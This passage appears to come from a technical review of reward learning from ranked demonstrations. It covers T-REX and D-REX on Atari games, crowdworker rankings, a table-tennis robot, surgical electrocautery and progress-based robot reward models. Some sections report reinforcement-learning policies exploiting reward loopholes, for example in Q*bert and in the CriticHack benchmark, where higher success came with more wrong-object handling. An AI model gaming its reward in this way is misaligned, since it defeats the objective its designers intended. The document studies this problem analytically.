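Atari games have more varied goals than locomotion tasks, where the goal is to move forward. T-REX and D-REX learned to play these games from fixed sets of ranked recordings, with no new comparisons during training. The learned policies usually beat the best demonstration in games where a player scores by doing the same thing repeatedly, such as breaking bricks, but did badly in games with mazes. Tests on physical robots are much rarer and mostly use tasks where success is easy to measure.

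### Eight games without a visible score

For each of eight video games, Brown and colleagues recorded 12 complete games by PPO policies at different stages of training and ranked them by final score. The reward network received four consecutive screen images at a time. They blanked out the score and the number of lives, because the network might otherwise have learned just to read the score. They also hid some other counters, such as the car's race position in the driving game Enduro. The network therefore had no input that nearly equalled the true reward, unlike in HalfCheetah, where x-velocity does.

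PPO then trained a new policy on the learned reward for 50 million frames. The T-REX scores below are averages over 30 games for the best of three random seeds. The last column gives the authors' assessment of whether the learned reward also correctly ranked runs that were better than the demonstrations.

| Game | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | T-REX | Reward extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
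| Beam Rider | 686 | 1,332 | 3,335.7 | accurate |
| Breakout | 14.5 | 32 | 221.3 | accurate |
| Enduro | 39.8 | 84 | 586.8 | accurate |
| Hero | 6,742 | 13,235 | 0 | weak |
| Pong | −15.6 | −6 | −2.0 | weak |
| Q*bert | 627 | 800 | 32,345.8 | weak |
| Seaquest | 373.3 | 600 | 747.3 | accurate |
| Space Invaders | 332.9 | 600 | 1,032.5 | accurate |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight games and more than doubled that demonstration's score in four. Behavioural cloning from observation scored below the average demonstration in all eight, so copying the demonstrations doesn't explain T-REX's gains.

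To see what the networks had learned, Brown and colleagues searched the recordings for the images with the highest and lowest learned reward. In Breakout, the highest-reward image had many bricks missing, and the lowest had none missing. In Space Invaders, the highest-reward image showed every alien destroyed and the player's barriers intact, which no demonstration had achieved. The learned rewards extrapolated in the right direction from images alone, so T-REX can work without being given the objective directly as an input. But both games show progress as the number of bricks or aliens left, which only falls until the player clears the screen.

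In Seaquest, the player scores by shooting from a submarine but has to surface before the oxygen runs out, and the reward network's input didn't include the oxygen meter. T-REX beat the best demonstration by only 25%. D-REX, learning from different demonstrations, averaged 801 points over 20 games with a standard deviation of 4.4. Such uniform scores would fit a submarine that shoots until its oxygen runs out and never surfaces, although Brown and colleagues don't describe how the agent played.

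### Progress in the choice of snippets

Brown and colleagues restricted which snippets they compared in most of the games, but not in the locomotion tasks. The snippet from the better run had to start at the same time as the snippet from the worse run, or later. If the worse run's snippet began at step 800, the better run's could begin at step 2,000 but not at step 300. They report, without figures, that this worked better than choosing snippets at random. They suggest one likely reason is that it favours rewards that are "monotonically increasing as progress is made in the game."

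The restriction makes time a clue to the label. Even if a coin toss decided which of two equally good runs ranked higher, the snippet from the higher-ranked run would still tend to come from later in the game, so a network that detected only how far a game had advanced would predict the labels better than chance. This helps in Breakout, where players score by removing bricks and later images show fewer of them. It would be misleading if the goal were to reach some intermediate state and stay there. D-REX used the same restriction in its game experiments.

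Enduro shows that T-REX can work without this help. Training on short snippets produced a policy that scored no points, so Brown and colleagues compared whole runs instead, keeping one frame in every three to six. The resulting policy scored seven times as much as the best demonstration. Enduro's objective is also the closest to HalfCheetah's, since a player scores by driving fast enough to overtake other cars.

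A second design choice favoured survival. A sigmoid function mapped the learned reward to a value between 0 and 1 before PPO received it, so every frame of play earned a positive reward. The live-long baseline in the D-REX paper suggests that rewarding survival alone can account for a good part of the score in some games.

### Mazes and competing aims

Hero is T-REX's clearest failure. The player flies through a mine, blows up walls, kills creatures and rescues trapped people. PPO scored zero when trained on T-REX's reward. A PPO policy trained on the true score produced a demonstration that scored 13,235 points, so the game wasn't too hard for the reinforcement learner.

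Brown and colleagues attribute this to poor extrapolation and the game's complexity. The image with the lowest learned reward shows a bomb killing the player's character instead of destroying a wall. One speculative explanation is that the network learned from such images that explosions are bad, so the policy avoided using bombs and couldn't get past the walls. The network also had no access to the character's power level or inventory, which may have made the objective harder to infer.

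Another method, which combined demonstrations with 3,400 comparisons collected during training, did score in Hero with a learned reward. Brown and colleagues quote its score as 35,000 points, far below the 99,320 of its best demonstration. It had much better demonstrations than T-REX and also learned directly from the demonstrators' actions.

Brown and colleagues also trained T-REX on publicly available recordings of games played by human novices. They again used 12 per game and ranked them by true score.

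| Game | Average novice game | Best novice game | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 1,275.0 | 2,600 | 0 |
| Ms Pacman | 818.3 | 1,360 | 550.7 |
| Q*bert | 439.6 | 875 | 6,869.2 |
| Space Invaders | 290.0 | 470 | 1,092.0 |
| Video Pinball | 2,864.3 | 4,210 | 20,000.2 |

T-REX beat the best novice in three of the five games, so its gains don't depend on demonstrations from a reinforcement learner. According to Brown and colleagues, the failures in Montezuma's Revenge and Ms Pacman resemble the one in Hero because all three games combine a maze with several aims, such as collecting objects while avoiding enemies.

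T-REX's failure on Ms Pacman is better evidence about its reward than its failure on Montezuma's Revenge. Ordinary reinforcement learners are known to fail at Montezuma's Revenge even with the true score, because a player must complete a long sequence of moves before earning any points. We may therefore learn nothing about T-REX's reward from its score of 0 there. In Ms Pacman, points are available from the start, and T-REX still scored less than the average novice.

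Ms Pacman's objective also depends on combinations of things on the screen. Ghosts are usually deadly, but for a few seconds after the player eats a power pellet they are worth points. A network that assigned one fixed value to being near a ghost would therefore be wrong part of the time. Tien and colleagues' scratching robot failed on a reward that also required several conditions to hold at once.

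### Q*bert and Pong

The largest gain in the games, in Q*bert, is weak evidence of extrapolation. The player hops around a pyramid of cubes to change their colour while being chased by enemies. T-REX scored 40 times as much as the best demonstration, although its learned reward was poor at ranking runs better than the demonstrations. Brown and colleagues found that the policy scored by repeatedly luring an enemy called Coily into jumping off the edge, which no demonstration had shown.

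D-REX scored highly in Q*bert by exploiting what Brown and colleagues call a known loophole, which allows nearly unlimited points. In both cases, the policy found a way to earn a high true score that the learned reward did not clearly capture. If the goal had been to finish levels, the same behaviour would have counted as a failure.

Brown and colleagues report that D-REX beat the best demonstration by an average of 39% across six games, excluding Q*bert. That average includes a large loss in Pong and is dominated by Beam Rider, where the score more than tripled. The gains look more reliable when judged by the lowest score in each set of 20 test games. In five of the seven games, including Q*bert, even that score beat the best demonstration, although these results again came from the best of three seeds.

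Pong was D-REX's only failure. The demonstrator won by an average of 3.7 points and the cloned policy by 8.6, but the policy trained on the learned reward lost by 9.5.

Pong also shows that a measure of progress may track skill only up to a point. Brown and colleagues found that T-REX's reward favoured long, close games. Longer games are a sign of skill among losing players but not among winning ones, because the first player to reach 21 points wins. A player who loses 5–21 has played 26 points, and one who loses 15–21 has played 36. The longest possible game, at 21–20, has 41 points, but a player who wins 21–7 has played only 28.

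All of T-REX's Pong demonstrations were losses, the best by 6 points. A learned reward that favored long games would improve such a player until the two sides were about even, and T-REX's policy lost by 2 points. The same reward would make a player like D-REX's demonstrator, who usually won, worse. This could explain at most part of D-REX's result, because its policy lost by 9.5 points, which isn't a close game.

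In some games, D-REX also needed help to start playing at all. Brown and colleagues gave it "no-op" recordings of an idle player, which they ranked last. Four 500-step recordings per game were enough. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that doing nothing may be the best choice in extremely risky situations, so the fix assumes that acting serves the objective better than doing nothing.

### Rankings by crowdworkers

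In most of these experiments, the true score determined the ranking. To test human judgement, Brown and colleagues showed pairs of the PPO recordings to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers read a short description of the game's goal, then chose the better player or answered "Not Sure". Each pair received six answers, and the most common one became the label. The researchers excluded pairs with no clear answer, leaving 54 to 59 of the 66 possible pairs for each game.

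| Game | Correct labels | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, workers' labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 63.0% | 1,332 | 3,335.7 | 3,457.2 |
| Breakout | 88.1% | 32 | 221.3 | 253.2 |
| Enduro | 58.6% | 84 | 586.8 | 0.03 |
| Hero | 77.6% | 13,235 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Pong | 79.6% | −6 | −2.0 | −13.0 |
| Q*bert | 75.9% | 800 | 32,345.8 | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 80.4% | 600 | 747.3 | 655.3 |
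| Space Invaders | 84.7% | 600 | 1,032.5 | 1,005.3 |

With the workers' labels, T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. Label accuracy doesn't predict which games those were. For Beam Rider, the labels were right for 34 pairs and wrong for 20, yet the policy scored slightly more than it did with the true ranking. For Enduro, they were right for 34 pairs and wrong for 24, and the policy scored almost nothing.

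The choice of snippets may explain the difference. In Beam Rider, the better-labelled snippet never started earlier than the other, so even wrong labels favoured later play. Enduro was the only game without that restriction, so only the labels indicated which snippet was better. Brown and colleagues blame noise in Enduro's labels, which is compatible with this explanation. Training on Beam Rider with random labels and the same restriction would show how much the workers' judgements contributed.

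The human judges' labels were more accurate for Hero than for Beam Rider, but the Hero policy scored only 2.5 points. It had scored zero with a perfect ranking, so the judges did not cause the low score.

Judges can fairly easily tell which player did better in a video game by looking at how many bricks are missing or how many enemies have exploded. Judging would be much harder for the objectives that the locomotion tasks leave out. Few people could tell from a video whether a half-cheetah running at 1.7 metres per second is closer to a target of 2 than one running at 2.2, and nobody could see which of two gaits puts less wear on a knee. Judges might instead rely on something visible, such as speed or smoothness, and a majority vote wouldn't remove a bias that most of them shared.

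### A table-tennis stroke and a surgical tool

The SSRR paper includes a test on a physical robot. Chen and colleagues guided a Sawyer arm by hand through five weak topspin strokes at table tennis. The goal was to return the ball over the net with speed and spin. SSRR added nine levels of noise to the arm's movements and estimated how performance declined from one level to the next, without any human rankings.

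The learned stroke returned the ball at an average of 162 pixels per second in the video, 32% faster than the average demonstration. Chen and colleagues also claim 40% more topspin. They measured spin by the ball's downward acceleration, which rose by 14%, from 319 to 364 pixels per second squared. The 40% is presumably the increase after subtracting gravity, which is the same for every ball, from both figures.

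These comparisons are with the average demonstration, but the published standard deviations allow a rough comparison with the best one. The demonstrated speeds averaged 123 with a standard deviation of 37. If they were normally distributed, the fastest of five strokes would be expected to reach about 165, slightly more than the average learned stroke, so the robot may not have beaten its best demonstration on speed. Downward acceleration varied much less, with a standard deviation of 6.6, so no demonstration can have exceeded about 332. The average learned stroke beat the best demonstration on that measure.

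More speed and spin are better until the ball misses the table. The averages cover only ten successful strokes, although a quarter of the robot's attempts failed. Excluding the misses leaves out the part of the objective that limits how hard the robot should hit.

A medical experiment comes closer to an objective with a turning point, past which going further makes the result worse. *Reward Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations with Applications in Surgical Electrocautery* (Karimi, Ho and colleagues, 2024) used the T-REX loss to teach a surgical robot to cut tissue with a heated instrument. The instrument had to reach the points where one piece of tissue is attached to another, without overshooting in any direction. The network's inputs were the position of the instrument's tip and a compressed three-dimensional image of the scene.

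A formula ranked the demonstrations. For an instrument at distance d from the nearest attachment point, the reward at each step is

reward = 1 / (d² + ε)

where ε is 0.0001 in the simpler of two simulated tasks. If d is in metres, a step exactly at the point earns 10,000 and a step 10 centimetres away earns 99. The ranking therefore depended mostly on how many steps the instrument spent at or very near a target, which is a single measurable quantity.

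In simulation, the learned policies did 64% and 45% better than pure imitation on the two tasks. On a physical robot, the method succeeded in five of seven trials on beef muscle. Karimi and colleagues got good results from a reward that peaks at a particular place, whereas Tien and colleagues' Reacher arm failed at a similar goal. One difference is that the surgical network received the tip's position but not the joint angles and speeds that misled the Reacher network.

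However, the result concerns interpolation. A motion planner produced the demonstrations by sending the instrument to either an attachment point or a random place, so the recordings covered the target and the space around it. The policy had to learn to go straight to a place that many demonstrations had already visited. The reported gains are over imitation, which is easier to beat than the best demonstration.

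Karimi and colleagues suggest that people could supply such rankings, citing evidence that untrained viewers can judge surgical skill quickly and accurately from recordings. That would make the approach more practical for skills a viewer can see, but it wouldn't help with outcomes that appear only later, such as how well the tissue heals.

### Progress from the order of video frames

Many recent robot reward models rank moments within a successful attempt by time, on the assumption that later moments are closer to the goal. In its time-ordered experiments, T-REX instead ranked a learner's attempts, on the assumption that later attempts were better. *TimeRewarder* (2025), one of the recent robot models, trains a network on expert videos to predict how far apart in time two frames are. *Large Reward Models* (2026) derives three rewards from the same kind of timing: which of two images is closer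 to the goal, how far along the task is on an eleven-step scale, and whether it is complete.

The tasks are household and workshop jobs, such as pushing a cube to a marked spot, and success usually means finishing the job. Beating the best demonstration has little meaning here because an expert video already shows the job finished. A policy could still improve on the video by finishing faster or more reliably.

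Researchers also commonly test whether these models' scores track elapsed time. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) measures how well its model's predicted progress matches the true order of shuffled video frames. Any score that rises steadily with time would pass this test perfectly, even if it had nothing to do with the task. The paper also tests whether the model can tell successful attempts from failed ones.

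In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters by labelling 1,117 videos of real robots and running 27 reward models on them. Some videos showed a robot moving without making progress, or making progress and then losing it. The best models ranked whole attempts well enough to select good ones, but their moment-by-moment scores tracked elapsed time more closely than the state of the task. One version of Robo-Dopamine detected fewer than half of the cases in which the robot lost progress.

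Such errors matter more when a policy trains on the reward. Liang and colleagues describe another benchmark, CriticHack, in which optimising a policy against a fixed learned reward could raise both the success rate and the number of times the robot handled the wrong object. Someone who checked only the success rate would have seen an improvement.

Researchers are now adding labels for setbacks. According to *EgoTSR++* (2026), temporal order is a useful signal in successful demonstrations but does not define progress alone. One remedy is to train the network on successful videos played backwards, as examples of falling progress, but Liang and colleagues point out that a real robot's failures, such as dropping an object, happen forwards in time. *Event2Reward* (2026) trains on both timing and labels for whether progress rises, stalls or falls within an attempt. *Grana* (2026) resets progress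 on the current step after a failure but keeps the credit for completed steps. According to *ProcVLM* (2026), Robometer learns from comparisons between whole attempts and from progress within each one.

These methods get turning points from extra data rather than by extrapolation. They also need a task with an end state. A half-cheetah running at a steady 2 metres per second is no closer to finishing in its last second than in its first, so the order of the frames can't be used to determine whether 2 metres per second is the right speed.

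### Holding everything but the objective fixed

Neither the games nor the robots show how much of the difference in results comes from the objective. T-REX took screen images as input in Breakout, with restricted snippets and no control cost, but about a hundred numbers in Ant, with random snippets and a control cost. Any of these differences could explain why it succeeded in one and failed in the other. Hero and Breakout are more alike, sharing the network design, number of recordings and training algorithm, but Hero is also harder to explore and had more of its counters hidden. Many recent robot models start from large vision-language models, which may already associate an instruction with pictures of the finished task, so the ranking may contribute little to their success.

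Breakout's published scores allow one comparison in which only the objective changes. If the goal were to finish as close as possible to 60 points, the 12 demonstrations would be ranked in the same order as they are when the goal is the highest score, because the best of them scored 32. T-REX would receive identical training data and could learn the same policy, which averages 221.3 points. That policy would miss the target by about 161 points on average, while even a demonstration that scored nothing would miss it by only 60.
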